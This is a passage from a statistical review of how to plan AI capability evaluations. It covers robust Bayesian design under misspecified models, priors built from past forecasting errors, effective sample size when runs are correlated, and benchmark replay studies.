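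Grünwald and van Ommen (2017), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models, and a Proposal for Repairing It*, studied Bayesian regressions that assume every data point has the same amount of noise when some have much less than others. In their simulations, the posterior favoured needlessly complex models and predicted worse than a simple model among the candidates. They proposed giving the data less weight by raising the likelihood to a power below 1.

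### Designs that allow for a wrong model

Several recent methods build such doubts into the plan. Abdulsamad, Iqbal and colleagues (2026), in *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design*, treat planning as a game against an imagined opponent. The experimenter chooses a design, and the opponent then changes the data-generating process so as to make the experiment as uninformative as possible. The changes must stay within a fixed Kullback-Leibler divergence of the experimenter's model, since an unrestricted opponent could make every experiment useless. The best response to the worst case is to update beliefs with

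$$q(\theta\mid D)\propto p(\theta)\,p(D\mid\theta)^{\alpha},\qquad 0<\alpha<1,$$

where a smaller α represents less trust in the model. The reduced weight that Grünwald and van Ommen proposed as a repair thus follows here from the game.

With two point hypotheses, this rule replaces the Bayes factor with its α-th power. For independent pass-or-fail runs, this is equivalent to counting each run as a fraction α of a run. In the batch example, the variance of the pass count at *p* = 0.1 is 2.95 times its value under the developer's model, so the 42 runs have an effective sample size of about 14, and α = 1/2.95 = 0.34 is a natural choice. Strong evidence for H1 then needs 13 passes instead of 10, and strong evidence for H0 allows at most 2 passes instead of 6. The chance of misleading evidence falls from 7.7% to 2.4% if *p* = 0.1, and from 11.2% to 0.9% if *p* = 0.3. But the chance of correctly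 finding strong evidence for H0 when *p* = 0.1 also falls, from 79% to 37%.

Abdulsamad and colleagues tested their method on a similar problem, comparing two versions of a product whose true success rates varied more than the binomial model allows. Across 10,000 simulated experiments, the ordinary Bayesian intervals contained the true values much less often than they should have, and lowering α improved their coverage. With 100 observations to divide between the versions, the average error in the estimated rates fell from 0.106 at α = 1 to 0.071 at α = 0.147, then rose to 0.120 at α = 0.011.

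The best designs changed as well. The optimal plan assigned 41 of the 100 observations to the first version at α = 1 and none at α = 0.147. The error was lower, but an experiment that never tests the first version adds no evidence about its performance. An evaluator who needs to compare two systems would have to require a minimum number of runs on each, even if the robust criterion leads to a different allocation.

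Barlas and colleagues replace the likelihood with a loss that measures how badly each parameter value fits the data. Their generalised, or "Gibbs", method uses this loss to update the prior, with a learning rate ω that controls how quickly beliefs change. Some of the losses give less weight to apparent outliers. They also choose experiments by the information expected from this modified update. They compared the method with ordinary Bayesian design on four problems, using a correct model, data with outliers and a wrong noise distribution.

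The advantage was clearest with outliers. In a drug-concentration problem where half the measurements could be outliers, the versions that discount outliers often predicted best. They did worse than the ordinary method when the model was correct, because they learned more slowly. One variant, which raises the likelihood to the power 0.2, got worse in the drug problem as wrongly modelled data accumulated. In a search for two signal sources, the ordinary method still performed well when the noise distribution was slightly wrong.

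The versions that discount outliers depend on how the likelihood changes when a measurement changes slightly, which is undefined for pass/fail results. For most capability evaluations, that leaves the version that raises the likelihood to a power.

Catanach and Das (2023), in *Metrics for Bayesian Optimal Experiment Design under Model Misspecification*, keep the ordinary analysis but judge a design by how it would perform if another model were true. Let *M* be the analyst's model, *M*\* the true one, *d* the design and θ the unknown quantity. Their expected generalised information gain is

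$$\mathrm{EGIG}(d)=E_{\theta,D\,\sim\,M^{*}}\left[\ln\frac{p(\theta\mid D,d,M)}{p(\theta\mid M)}\right].$$

It measures how much probability the analysis is expected to move towards the truth. Unlike ordinary expected information, it can be negative, in which case the analyst would do better to keep the prior. Catanach and Das applied it to engineering systems, including a model of an F-16.

The criterion also suits the batch example. Let θ denote the true hypothesis of the two, with even prior odds. Complete certainty in the truth is then worth ln 2 ≈ 0.69.

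| Runs in one batch | Expected gain if the runs are independent | Expected gain with batch variation |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.25 | 0.18 |
| 20 | 0.41 | 0.20 |
| 42 | 0.58 | 0.11 |
| 100 | 0.68 | about −0.23 |

The gain is greatest near 20 runs and turns negative at around 60, because the larger evaluations produce a few extremely confident mistakes. The developer's model wrongly predicts that more runs always help. Splitting the 42 runs into six batches of seven, each with its own success rate, would raise the effective sample size at *p* = 0.1 from 14 to about 33.

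Catanach and Das also propose a criterion called expected discriminatory information, which scores a design higher if it can reveal that the model is wrong. A single batch scores badly because a high pass count could mean a capable system or an unusual batch. With six batches, the developer can check whether the pass rates differ by more than chance. Similarly, repeated runs on each item can show whether some items are much harder than others, which one run per item can't. A design that spreads its runs and repeats some of them is useful under many failures of the model, so a planner can adopt it without knowing which failure to expect.

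With all of these methods, someone still has to decide how wrong the model might be. Abdulsamad and colleagues treat α as a subjective judgement, like a prior, and say that calibrating it as data arrive is an open problem. Barlas and colleagues note that most procedures for choosing a learning rate require data, which a planner doesn't have. They used rates of 1, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.4 on their four problems, and chose them with some knowledge of the errors they had built into the simulations. Catanach and Das's method requires either a list of alternative models or a calculation of how sensitive the design is to small changes in the assumed model.

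The value α = 0.34 in the batch example has the same weakness, because choosing it required knowing exactly how much the batches vary. It also applies only to 42 runs. With 100 runs in one batch, the matching value would be 0.18, so a developer who kept α = 0.34 while enlarging the evaluation would again overstate the evidence. If the batch rates had a standard deviation of 0.03 instead of 0.07, α = 0.71 would be enough for the original 42 runs. A planner can't choose between these values from theory and needs data from repeated batches in earlier evaluations of similar systems.

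## Forecasting records: how well a model's capability can be known in advance

A design prior states how uncertain the planner is about the success probability *p*, so it should be about as wide as the errors in similar past forecasts. Forecasters usually report a mean absolute error, the average distance between forecast and result. If the errors are roughly normal, their standard deviation σ is the mean absolute error divided by 0.80. A Beta prior with mean *m* and that standard deviation has

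$$a+b=\frac{m(1-m)}{\sigma^2}-1.$$

As before, *a* + *b* is roughly the number of earlier runs that the prior is worth.

### The same model on newer problems

In *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026) measured how quickly a model's scores go out of date. Some of their data come from LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark that keeps adding problems and records when each one appeared. They took published results for 28 models on 1,055 problems from May 2023 to April 2025, and used each model's score on one month's problems to predict its score on a later month's. After they combined related models into 20 families, the mean absolute error was 0.082 at a one-month lag and 0.187 at twelve months.

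For a forecast near 0.5, those errors correspond to standard deviations of 0.103 and 0.234, which match Beta priors equivalent to about 23 and 4 runs. A flat prior is equivalent to 2 runs, so a year-old score is only slightly better than no forecast.

The one-month figure is probably too pessimistic. LiveCodeBench has only about 44 problems a month. If a model solves half of all problems, chance in which problems appear gives its monthly score a standard deviation of about 0.075, and two monthly scores will differ by 0.085 on average even if nothing has changed. Chance could explain the whole one-month error. A planner wants to know the underlying success rate rather than next month's noisy score, and for that purpose the forecast may be worth as many as 44 runs. The same correction barely changes the twelve-month prior, because real change accounts for most of the twelve-month error.

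Thomas and colleagues also tested 19 open models on 12 other datasets, with tasks such as classifying patents and answering financial questions. Most of these datasets have thousands of examples a year, so chance affects the scores less. Predicting a model's score from the previous year's gave a mean absolute error of 0.020, compared with 0.031 when using the average of all earlier years. Near *p* = 0.5, an error of 0.020 corresponds to a prior worth about 400 runs, so a recent result for the same model on the same kind of task can be a very good forecast.

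The conversion needs care when the forecast is low, as it often is for dangerous capabilities. With *m* = 0.2 and the twelve-month error, the formula gives Beta(0.38, 1.53), which puts nearly 40% of its weight on success probabilities below 0.05, and a forecaster who says 20% rarely means that. A more natural assumption is that errors have the same size on the log-odds scale, where a given error moves *p* less when *p* is near 0 or 1. The prior is then about Beta(1.2, 4.9), equivalent to 6 runs.

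### Forecasts for a new model

A planner usually has to forecast the capability of an untested model. If earlier models have attempted the same items, their results can supply a prior. Wu, Nair and Candès (2026), in *Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees*, collected pass-or-fail results for about 4,400 models on 21,600 questions from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models. They sorted the models by release date, used the older half as historical data and treated the newer half as new models to evaluate.

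Their factor model gives each model *i* a list of proficiencies *u*ᵢ and each question *j* a list of demands *v*ⱼ, and it sets the chance of a correct answer to

$$P(\text{model } i \text{ passes item } j)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-u_i\cdot v_j}}.$$

A new model's proficiencies have a normal prior with the mean and covariance of the earlier models' proficiencies. To get a design prior on *p*, a planner can draw many sets of proficiencies from this prior, compute the average chance of passing the planned items for each set, and use the distribution of those averages.

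The prior also changes sensibly as results arrive. Suppose only one proficiency matters and the new model's estimated chance of passing a typical item is 20%, with a standard deviation of 1 on the log-odds scale. Wu and colleagues' updating rule then raises the estimate for similar items to 33% after one pass, but lowers it only to 17% after one failure.

The factor model predicted which questions a new model would pass, without using any of that model's answers. Its predictions were right 80% of the time for the quarter of new models it predicted best, and 66% for the quarter it predicted worst. Those percentages are hard to turn into a prior, because predicting "fail" every time is also right 66% of the time for a model that fails 66% of the questions. The reduction in the number of questions needed is more informative. Wu and colleagues used the predictions to choose which questions to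 ask, with a limit of 7.5% of the question bank. Each chosen question replaced 5.4 questions picked uniformly at random for the best-predicted quarter, and 2.6 for the worst-predicted quarter. When they deleted the newest half of the history, the average remained between 3.3 and 3.6.

These results are encouraging, but many open models are fine-tuned variants of a few base models, and a new variant is presumably easier to predict than a new generation of models.

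A laboratory without item-level records can forecast a new model's score from its scores on other benchmarks. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) tests a predictor called BenchPress on 27 models, each time training it only on models released earlier. For the median model, the typical error was 9.20 points with one of the new model's scores as input, 4.83 with five and 2.57 with ten. If errors are normally distributed, a median error is 0.67 standard deviations, so 9.20 points corresponds to a prior worth about 12 runs.

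The later figures may overstate the method's accuracy, because the paper's pooled error counts each revealed score as an error of zero. If the figures for individual models follow the same rule, the median error for a model with 25 scores, ten of them revealed, is the third-smallest of its errors on the fifteen unrevealed scores.

### Trends, capability profiles and task descriptions

Before a model exists, a planner can only extrapolate from its predecessors. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) tested six ways to do this on 38 models and chose a two-step method that predicts a model's Elo rating (a score based on people's preferences between models' answers) from its release date, then its benchmark score from the rating. For SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, the paper forecast that by the start of 2026 agents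 with little elicitation would solve 54% and state-of-the-art agents would solve 87%. This 33-point gap is larger than any forecasting error discussed here, so a planner has to decide how much elicitation the evaluation will use before choosing a prior.

The trend can also be uncertain. METR (January 2026), in *Time Horizon 1.1*, found that the length of task that models complete half the time had doubled every 89 days since 2024. The UK AI Security Institute (May 2026), in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, gives a doubling time of 4.2 months for the length of task that models complete 80% of the time. Over six months, task length would grow fourfold at the first rate and 2.7-fold at the second. To turn either rate into a success probability on a particular set of items, the planner would also need a model of how success falls as tasks get longer.

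*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) examines why multiple-choice accuracy is hard to predict from the size of training runs. Accuracy depends on the training loss through several transformations, which weaken the connection between the two. The paper analyzes whole model families after the fact, without backtesting, and argues that a useful predictor should identify sudden changes well in advance.

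Another approach is to estimate a model's underlying capabilities and use them to predict its performance on new tasks. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, found that the main factor in ordinary factor models of benchmark scores is largely a proxy for model size. In Kearns's alternative, size influences capabilities, which in turn influence scores with some measurement error. It predicted scores on held-out benchmarks better than models based on scaling laws alone.

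Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026), in *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, rate each benchmark item from 0 to 5 on how much it demands each of 18 capabilities, then infer a system's level on each capability from its results. They compare this with knowing how high an athlete can jump, which is more predictive than knowing the share of past jumps the athlete cleared. To describe real jobs, they asked 410 employees how important each capability was for their work. Importance is a relative weight, so the resulting scores can rank systems for a task but can't show whether a system is good enough to do it, and therefore don't give a planner a value of *p*.

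A description of the task can be enough for a rough forecast of a model's score, even before anyone has built the benchmark. In *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models*, Park, Mendes and colleagues (2025) collected 2,290 published scores of GPT-4 and GPT-4o and asked GPT-5 to predict each one from a description that left out the dataset's name and results. GPT-5's mean absolute error was 14.7 points on results from 2023 and 2024 and 14.8 on results from 2025. Always guessing the average score would have given errors of 21.4 and 23.0. The 2025 papers appeared after GPT-5's training data ends, so the similar error on them suggests that GPT-5 wasn't simply remembering published results.

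Park and colleagues also asked seven doctoral students in language processing and machine learning to predict 20 scores each. The students' mean error was 19.6 points, compared with 21.7 for guessing the average. GPT-5 did better than the students on the same tasks. The student result is based on only 140 predictions, so it is weak evidence about experts in general.

The table converts the measured errors into runs, assuming normal errors and a forecast near 0.5.

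| Forecast based on | Source | Error, in points | Runs the prior is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model's score last year, 12 datasets | Thomas and colleagues | 2.0 (mean) | about 400 |
| Same model's score last month, LiveCodeBench | Thomas and colleagues | 8.2 (mean) | 23 |
| One score on another benchmark | *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* | 9.2 (median) | 12 |
| Task description, read by GPT-5 | Park and colleagues | 14.8 (mean) | 6 |
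| Same model's score a year ago, LiveCodeBench | Thomas and colleagues | 18.7 (mean) | 4 |
| Task description, read by doctoral students | Park and colleagues | 19.6 (mean) | 3 |
| Average score on all tasks | Park and colleagues | 23.0 (mean) | 2 |

Most of the forecasts for a new model or task provide no more information than a dozen runs would. If runs take little time and money, the planner will learn more from a short pilot than from any of these forecasts. The forecasts are more useful when each run takes an expert a day to grade.

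### What forecast accuracy does to the plan

Suppose the forecast is 0.5 and the planner wants at most a 20% chance of an inconclusive result. The two LiveCodeBench errors correspond roughly to the design priors Beta(11.5, 11.5) and Beta(2, 2). After *k* passes in *n* runs, the Bayes factor for *p* = 0.6 over *p* = 0.4 is 1.5 raised to the power 2*k* − *n*. When *n* is even, strong evidence for either hypothesis requires the numbers of passes and failures to differ by at least six. The table gives the first *n* at which the chance of an inconclusive result is 20% or less.

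| Hypotheses | Runs needed, prior worth 23 | Runs needed, prior worth 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 against 0.6 | 84 | 36 |
| 0.1 against 0.3 | 11 | 15 |

In the first row, the *better* forecast requires more than twice as many runs because the vaguer prior puts more weight on values that a small evaluation can easily classify, as the flat prior did in Kelter and Pawel's lung cancer trial. In the second row, the forecast is well above both hypotheses, and the better forecast reduces the number of runs because it puts almost no weight on the hard-to-classify values around 0.19.

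A more accurate forecast therefore doesn't always reduce the number of runs an evaluation needs, but it does make the estimate of that number more reliable. If the planner in the first row budgets 36 runs using the vague prior when the sharper one is justified, the true chance of an inconclusive result is 39%, not 20%. Changing the hypotheses may then be better than doing 84 runs.

### Why past accuracy may not carry over

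The conversion from error to prior assumes that the next forecast will be about as accurate as the earlier ones. A developer can break this assumption by changing how it trains its models. Pimpale and colleagues warn that their forecasts leave out recent gains from letting models compute for longer on each answer, and so may be too low. A trend fitted before such a change cannot show how large the change will be. Adding more data from the old period makes the trend look more certain but does not fix this problem.

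Leaked test items can also distort the record. LiveCodeBench includes problems published before some models' training cutoffs, so a model may score better on older problems because it has seen them. Leakage could explain part of the twelve-month error. Thomas and colleagues repeated one analysis using only problems published after each model's cutoff, and the latest score still predicted better than the historical average. This supports their advice to use recent results, but it doesn't show how much of the 0.187 comes from leakage.

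SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark in the 87% forecast, had a similar problem. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026) describes an audit in which OpenAI found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training. OpenAI also found that at least 59.4% of the 138 problems it audited had tests that reject correct solutions. Those problems make up about 16% of the benchmark, so a system that wrote correct solutions without having seen the tests would score about 84% at most. A score of 87% might therefore confirm the trend forecast but overstate how well the system writes software.

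Most forecasting studies also rely on models with many published results. Park and colleagues predict scores for only two models, and *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* includes only models with more than 20 known scores. A developer testing an unreleased system on private items has no such results for that system. The system may also differ from its published predecessors because the developer was trying to improve the capability being tested.

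Experts can also misjudge the pace of change. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...*, the Forecasting Research Institute (2026) concludes from recent benchmark results that its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. If experts share this bias, averaging more of their forecasts won't remove it. A narrow prior centred on the panel's median would then give too little weight to the possibility that a system is highly capable, which is the case that matters most for safety.

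AI forecasters can also predict too much improvement. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026) tested whether language models could predict the outcome of training and optimisation runs already in progress. No forecaster did better across all sources of data than simply predicting the latest observed value. In runs where the best result never improved again, GPT-5.6 Sol predicted a gain of more than 1% in 81% of its answers and Claude Opus 5 in 85%. LC-PFN, a network built to extrapolate learning curves, did so in only 25%. Planners therefore can't correct every forecast by raising it, and they need a track record for the kind of forecaster they are using.

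Even an unbiased forecaster may occasionally make large errors that a normal distribution with the same average error would almost rule out. In the 12 datasets that Thomas and colleagues studied, the largest errors grew most as results got older. A single Beta prior fitted to the average error will therefore understate the chance of a large error.

### Mixture priors, ranges of priors and pilot runs

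A mixture prior allows for the possibility that the forecast is useless. The planner gives weight ω to the prior based on the forecast and the remaining weight to a much vaguer one. After some data *D*, the weight on the forecast becomes

$$\omega'=\frac{\omega\,P(D\mid \text{forecast prior})}{\omega\,P(D\mid \text{forecast prior})+(1-\omega)\,P(D\mid \text{vague prior})}.$$

For example, suppose the planner puts 80% weight on a forecast prior of Beta(11.5, 11.5) and 20% on a flat prior, then does ten runs. Five passes raise the weight on the forecast to 90%. Ten passes lower it to 15% and raise the expected success probability to 0.88. With the forecast prior alone, ten passes would raise the expected success probability only to 0.65.

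Statisticians often use such mixtures when they borrow data from earlier clinical trials. Ratta, Saint-Hilary and colleagues (2026), in *On the interplay between prior weight and variance of the robustification component*, show that making the vague part too wide can cause problems. In their example, historical data provide a prior for the control group's average, and the vague part is so wide that it gives every particular result an extremely low probability. As a result, the analysis keeps relying on the historical data however badly they conflict with the new data. The false-positive rate approaches 100% once the control group's true average is half a standard deviation above its historical value.

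The usual fix is a vague part that carries as much information as one observation. But Ratta and colleagues find that this part pulls the estimate towards its own centre, so the false-positive rate still climbs when the conflict is very large. They recommend a wide vague part, with the mixture weight chosen to suit its width. The problem is milder for a success probability, which must lie between 0 and 1, because this limits how wide a flat prior can be. The planner still has to justify the weight. The 20% weight above would be reasonable for a laboratory where two of the last ten forecasts were badly wrong, but few laboratories appear to keep such records.

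If nobody can agree on a weight, the planner can calculate the size under several priors. For 0.4 against 0.6, the evaluation needs 36 runs with a prior worth 4, 84 with a prior worth 23 and about 110 with a prior worth 44. A planner who is certain that *p* = 0.5 needs about 390. Planning for the worst case takes many runs, and may take more than any budget allows if the range of priors is wide enough. The range can still help set the maximum number of runs in a sequential design.

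Pilot runs replace part of the forecast with data on the system itself. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* found that a few results from the new model improved predictions more than adding historical models did. In the example with 0.4 and 0.6, a planner who starts from Beta(2, 2) and gets five passes in ten pilot runs has a Beta(7, 7) prior for the remaining runs. The Bayes factor is still 1, and the evaluation needs another 66 runs, for a total of 76 instead of the original 36. If nine of the ten pilot runs pass, the Bayes factor is about 26 and the evaluation can stop.

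The pilot runs can count towards the final Bayes factor if the hypotheses and analysis priors were fixed before the pilot began. If the developer uses the pilot to choose the hypotheses, the final analysis should leave those runs out, so they add no evidence to it. A pilot can also mislead if it uses weaker prompts or tools than the main evaluation. Pimpale and colleagues forecast 54% and 87% for different levels of elicitation, which shows how large that error could be.

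### The case for stating an imperfect prior

Even when forecasts are this poor, a planner has reason to state a prior rather than run as many items as the budget allows. Choosing 36 runs for 0.4 against 0.6 already implies a view about *p*. With a target of 20% inconclusive results, 36 runs is sensible under the vague prior but far too few under the sharper one. A colleague can challenge a written prior by pointing to an earlier model or a past forecasting error, which is much harder to do with an unexplained number of runs.

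A design prior doesn't affect the published Bayes factor. The strongest objection to deriving a prior from a formula, that this can make a guess look like a measurement, is therefore more serious for an analysis prior. Similarly, Wu and colleagues use a factor model's forecasts to choose which questions to ask, but their confidence intervals remain valid even if the factor model is wrong. For the quarter of evaluated models that it predicted worst, the evaluation saved fewer queries, but the 95% intervals still contained the true score nearly 95% of the time.

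Writing down each forecast before the evaluation also creates the record the next planner needs. Even a short, imprecise record is much better than none. If the errors are independent and normal, ten forecasts determine their standard deviation to within about 22%, and the number of runs the prior is worth to within about 45%. For a prior estimated to be worth 23 runs, that is a range of roughly 13 to 33.

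## Replays and audits of recorded results: whether runs are independent and correctly scored

A good forecast of *p* is of little use if the likelihood is wrong. The plan of 42 runs to distinguish *p* = 0.1 from *p* = 0.3 assumes that every run is independent and has the same success probability, and that the scorer records a pass only when the system has succeeded. Researchers have published enough item-by-item results to check both assumptions.

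### Effective sample size

A system finds some items easier than others. Let θᵢ be its success probability on item *i*, and let *p* be the average over all the items the evaluator could have used. A run's result then varies for two reasons: the evaluator may draw an easy or a hard item, and the system may succeed or fail on that particular attempt. The intraclass correlation ρ is the share of the variance that comes from the items:

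$$\rho=\frac{\sigma_b^2}{\sigma_b^2+\sigma_w^2}.$$

Here σ*b*² is the variance of θᵢ across items and σ*w*² is the average variance between runs of the same item. For pass-or-fail scores, they sum to *p*(1 − *p*). The correlation is 0 if all items are equally hard for the system, and 1 if the system always passes some items and always fails the others.

If the evaluator draws *n* items at random and runs each one *T* times, the variance of the observed pass rate is

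$$\frac{\sigma_b^2}{n}+\frac{\sigma_w^2}{nT}=\frac{p(1-p)}{nT}\,\bigl[1+(T-1)\rho\bigr].$$

With *nT* independent runs, the variance would be *p*(1 − *p*)/(*nT*). The bracket, which survey statisticians call the design effect, is the factor by which the correlation inflates it. The effective sample size is therefore

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{nT}{1+(T-1)\rho}.$$

If runs on the same item have a correlation of 0.5, four runs on each of ten items count as 40/2.5 = 16 independent runs. Further runs on those items add little, because the effective sample size can't exceed *n*/ρ, which is 20 here. Forty items with one run each count as 40 independent runs however much the items differ, since a random attempt at a random item passes with probability *p*.

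The plan of 42 runs is therefore correct for 42 separately drawn items. With four runs per item and a correlation of 0.5, the developer would need 27 items and 108 runs to get the same information. The table shows the effect of making 40 runs on ten items instead. The calculation assumes that θᵢ follows a Beta distribution. In each cell, the first figure is for *p* = 0.1 and the second is for *p* = 0.3.

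| Design and analysis | Strong evidence for the truth | Misleading evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 40 items, one run each | 79% / 80% | 0.5% / 0.9% |
| 10 items, four runs each, analysed as 40 independent runs | 72% / 69% | 5.1% / 7.2% |
| 10 items, four runs each, analysed with the correct correlation | 51% / 55% | 1.5% / 2.0% |
| 16 items, one run each | 51% / 55% | 1.7% / 2.6% |

Ignoring the correlation makes misleading evidence roughly eight to ten times as common. An analysis that accounts for the correlation has almost the same chances as 16 independent runs, so the effective sample size is a good guide to the Bayes factor as well as the variance.

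### A likelihood in which items differ

The correct analysis in the third row uses a beta-binomial likelihood for each item. A Beta distribution with parameters *a* and *b* has an intraclass correlation of 1/(*a* + *b* + 1), so a correlation of 0.5 means *a* + *b* = 1. H0 becomes Beta(0.1, 0.9) and H1 becomes Beta(0.3, 0.7). These distributions describe how items differ, while *p* is still exactly 0.1 or 0.3. If item *i* passes *k*ᵢ times in *T* runs, the Bayes factor is a product over items:

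$$\mathrm{BF}_{10}=\prod_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\mathrm{B}(a_1+k_i,\;b_1+T-k_i)\,/\,\mathrm{B}(a_1,b_1)}{\mathrm{B}(a_0+k_i,\;b_0+T-k_i)\,/\,\mathrm{B}(a_0,b_0)}.$$

Each item multiplies the Bayes factor by the following amount:

| Passes in four runs of one item | If runs are independent | With a correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.37 | 0.61 |
| 1 | 1.4 | 1.9 |
| 2 | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 21 | 3.0 |
| 4 | 81 | 4.1 |

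Four passes on one item are mostly repeated evidence that the system can do that item. But under the independent model they give odds of 81 to 1 for the more capable hypothesis, and two such items would far outweigh everything else in a ten-item evaluation.

A planner rarely knows ρ, but can give it a prior. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, use a suitable hierarchical model, one in which the item probabilities themselves come from a distribution with unknown parameters. A parameter *d* controls how similar the groups of questions are, with ρ = 1/(1 + *d*). For planning, the evaluator fixes *p* under each hypothesis and averages over *d*:

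$$P(k_1,\dots,k_n\mid p)=\int \pi(d)\prod_{i=1}^{n}\mathrm{BetaBin}\bigl(k_i\mid T,\;dp,\;d(1-p)\bigr)\,dd.$$

With one run per item, *d* drops out of the formula. With repeated runs, the differences between items help to estimate it.

Bowyer and colleagues proposed the model because the usual shortcuts fail in small evaluations. They simulated evaluations of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions and checked how often a confidence interval contained the true success rate. The standard 95% interval, which assumes that the average score is normally distributed, contained it only 92.5% of the time at 100 questions. That interval also shrinks to zero width if a system passes every question. When questions come in related groups, Miller recommends adjusting the standard error for the grouping, but Bowyer and colleagues found that this doesn't restore the stated coverage when data are scarce. Bayesian intervals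 did much better, partly because the main simulations draw the true rates from the same prior that the intervals assume. But the Wilson interval, which uses no prior, also did well on independent questions. Pawel and Held's large-sample formulas also assume a normally distributed estimate, so a planner with a few dozen runs has another reason to use exact sums.

More complicated hierarchies need simulation. In *Sample Size Determination for Bayesian Hierarchical Models Commonly Used in Psycholinguistics*, Vasishth, Yadav and colleagues (2022) planned a reading experiment in which both participants and sentences vary. They simulated 100 data sets at each sample size and fitted the full model to each one, which took about 40 hours on a 40-core server. The chance of a Bayes factor above 10 was 64% with 42 participants, 82% with 210 and 88% with 378. The number of sentences stayed at 16, so adding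 participants could not reduce the uncertainty from the sentences. With 100 simulations per size, the standard errors are three to five percentage points, so the 82% and 88% figures may not really differ. Vasishth and colleagues also warn against averaging scores over items before the analysis, because this hides variation that the model needs.

### How correlated recorded runs are

A correlation of 0.5 between runs of the same question is realistic for AI agents. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, ran most of their systems 64 times on each question of two benchmarks. On GAIA, whose questions require web search and other tools, correlations ranged from 0.63 to 0.77 for GPT-5 and from 0.30 to 0.66 for GPT-4o across three levels of difficulty. On 50 questions from FRAMES, which tests whether a system can combine facts from several documents, they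 ranged from 0.50 to 0.74 across eight systems. At these correlations, four runs of one question give as much information as 1.2 to 2.1 independent runs.

Mustahsan and colleagues treat a high correlation as desirable because it means that an agent behaves consistently, but for a planner it also means that repeated runs add little information. They recommend using a fixed budget to cover as many items as possible and repeating runs only when no items are left, which follows from the variance formula above. The paper also gives a simpler standard error that treats all runs as independent. For questions run 64 times each with a correlation of 0.77, it would be about seven times too small.

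Estimating the correlation from a small pilot is risky too. The paper's estimator uses the variance of the observed item averages as σ*b*², but those averages include noise from the runs, which inflates the estimate when there are few runs. For GPT-4o on GAIA's easiest level, the estimated correlation was 0.648 with two runs per question and 0.561 with 64. Subtracting σ*w*²/*T* from the variance of the item averages, where *T* is the number of runs per question, removes this bias.

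Items can also be related to each other, for example because an author wrote many versions of one problem. The same formula applies, with the number of items per source in place of *T*. In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) tested it on GSM-Symbolic, a set of school mathematics problems with many variants generated from each template. Variants of one template had a correlation of about 0.74. By the formula, 100 problems made from ten templates provide only as much information as 13 unrelated problems. The measured standard deviation of the score was 9.2 percentage points with ten templates and 2.7 with a hundred. With ten templates, ordinary 95% intervals contained the true score only 51% of the time.

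Software tasks from the same code repository were much less alike, with a typical correlation of about 0.04 in SWE-bench Verified. Even so, 40 tasks from two repositories gave about as much precision as 26 tasks drawn at random. Most of the similarity arose because some repositories had harder tasks, and adjusting for difficulty removed much of it.

Qiu could predict these losses in advance, which is useful for planners. Using results from ten earlier systems on SWE-bench Verified, Qiu predicted the typical loss for 119 other systems to within 3%, as long as the evaluation covered at least two repositories. Results from three earlier systems were nearly as good. On GSM-Symbolic, the textbook formula understated the increase in the standard deviation by 13–21% because the comparison design had drawn many of the available templates without replacement, which made its scores unusually stable.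 A formula that included this effect was almost exactly right. Planners can't make such a prediction from an evaluation with only one source, because its results don't show how much sources differ.

### Replays of finished benchmarks

Recorded results can also show how often a smaller evaluation would have reached the same verdict. In *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?*, Huang (2026) revealed the results of completed benchmarks a few tasks at a time, in 500 or more random orders for each pair of systems. At each stage, Huang resampled the tasks seen so far and concluded that system A was or wasn't better than system B only if at least 95% of the resamples agreed. The tasks also had to cover every group, such as every code repository, roughly in proportion to its size. If either condition wasn't met, the comparison was left unresolved.

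A share of the tasks counted as enough if it met three targets. The rule could reach a wrong verdict in at most 5% of the cases where A was better on the full benchmark, and in at most 5% of those where it wasn't, with unresolved cases included in both totals. At most 5% of cases could end in a verdict before the tasks covered every group, and at most 25% of comparisons could stay unresolved. These targets resemble a planner's limits on misleading and inconclusive results. At the strictest threshold, where A only has to score higher than B by any margin, the answer varied enormously:

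| Benchmark | Tasks | Share needed | Tasks needed | Tasks for equal precision about new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld (operating simulated apps) | 585 | 15% | 88 | about 104 |
| tau-bench (customer service with tools) | 278 | 25% | 70 | about 94 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 496 | 90% | 447 | about 4,500 |
| SWE-bench Lite | 300 | more than 95% | none tested | – |

SWE-bench Lite failed because 27.25% of its comparisons were still unresolved after 95% of the tasks were done. On SWE-bench Verified, running a quarter of the tasks kept wrong verdicts rare but left 94% of comparisons unresolved, so reporting only the error rate would have made that many tasks look sufficient.

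Huang's rule explains part of these large budgets. Relaxing the coverage requirement by one task per repository let SWE-bench Lite meet the targets at 75%. Requiring a lead of more than ten percentage points, rather than any lead, reduced the budget needed to 35%. The tau-bench figure is based on only four systems.

The last column of the table, which is not from Huang's paper, matters more for a capability evaluation. The replay predicts the verdict of the finished benchmark, and Huang says explicitly that it doesn't estimate performance on future tasks. Once an evaluator has seen a fraction *f* of a benchmark's tasks at random, the remaining uncertainty about the final score has a variance of

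$$(1-f)\,\frac{\sigma^2}{n},$$

which reaches zero when every task is done. The uncertainty about new tasks of the same kind has a variance of σ²/*n* and doesn't vanish. To know the success rate on new tasks as precisely as *n* tasks determine the final score, an evaluator needs *n*/(1 − *f*) tasks.

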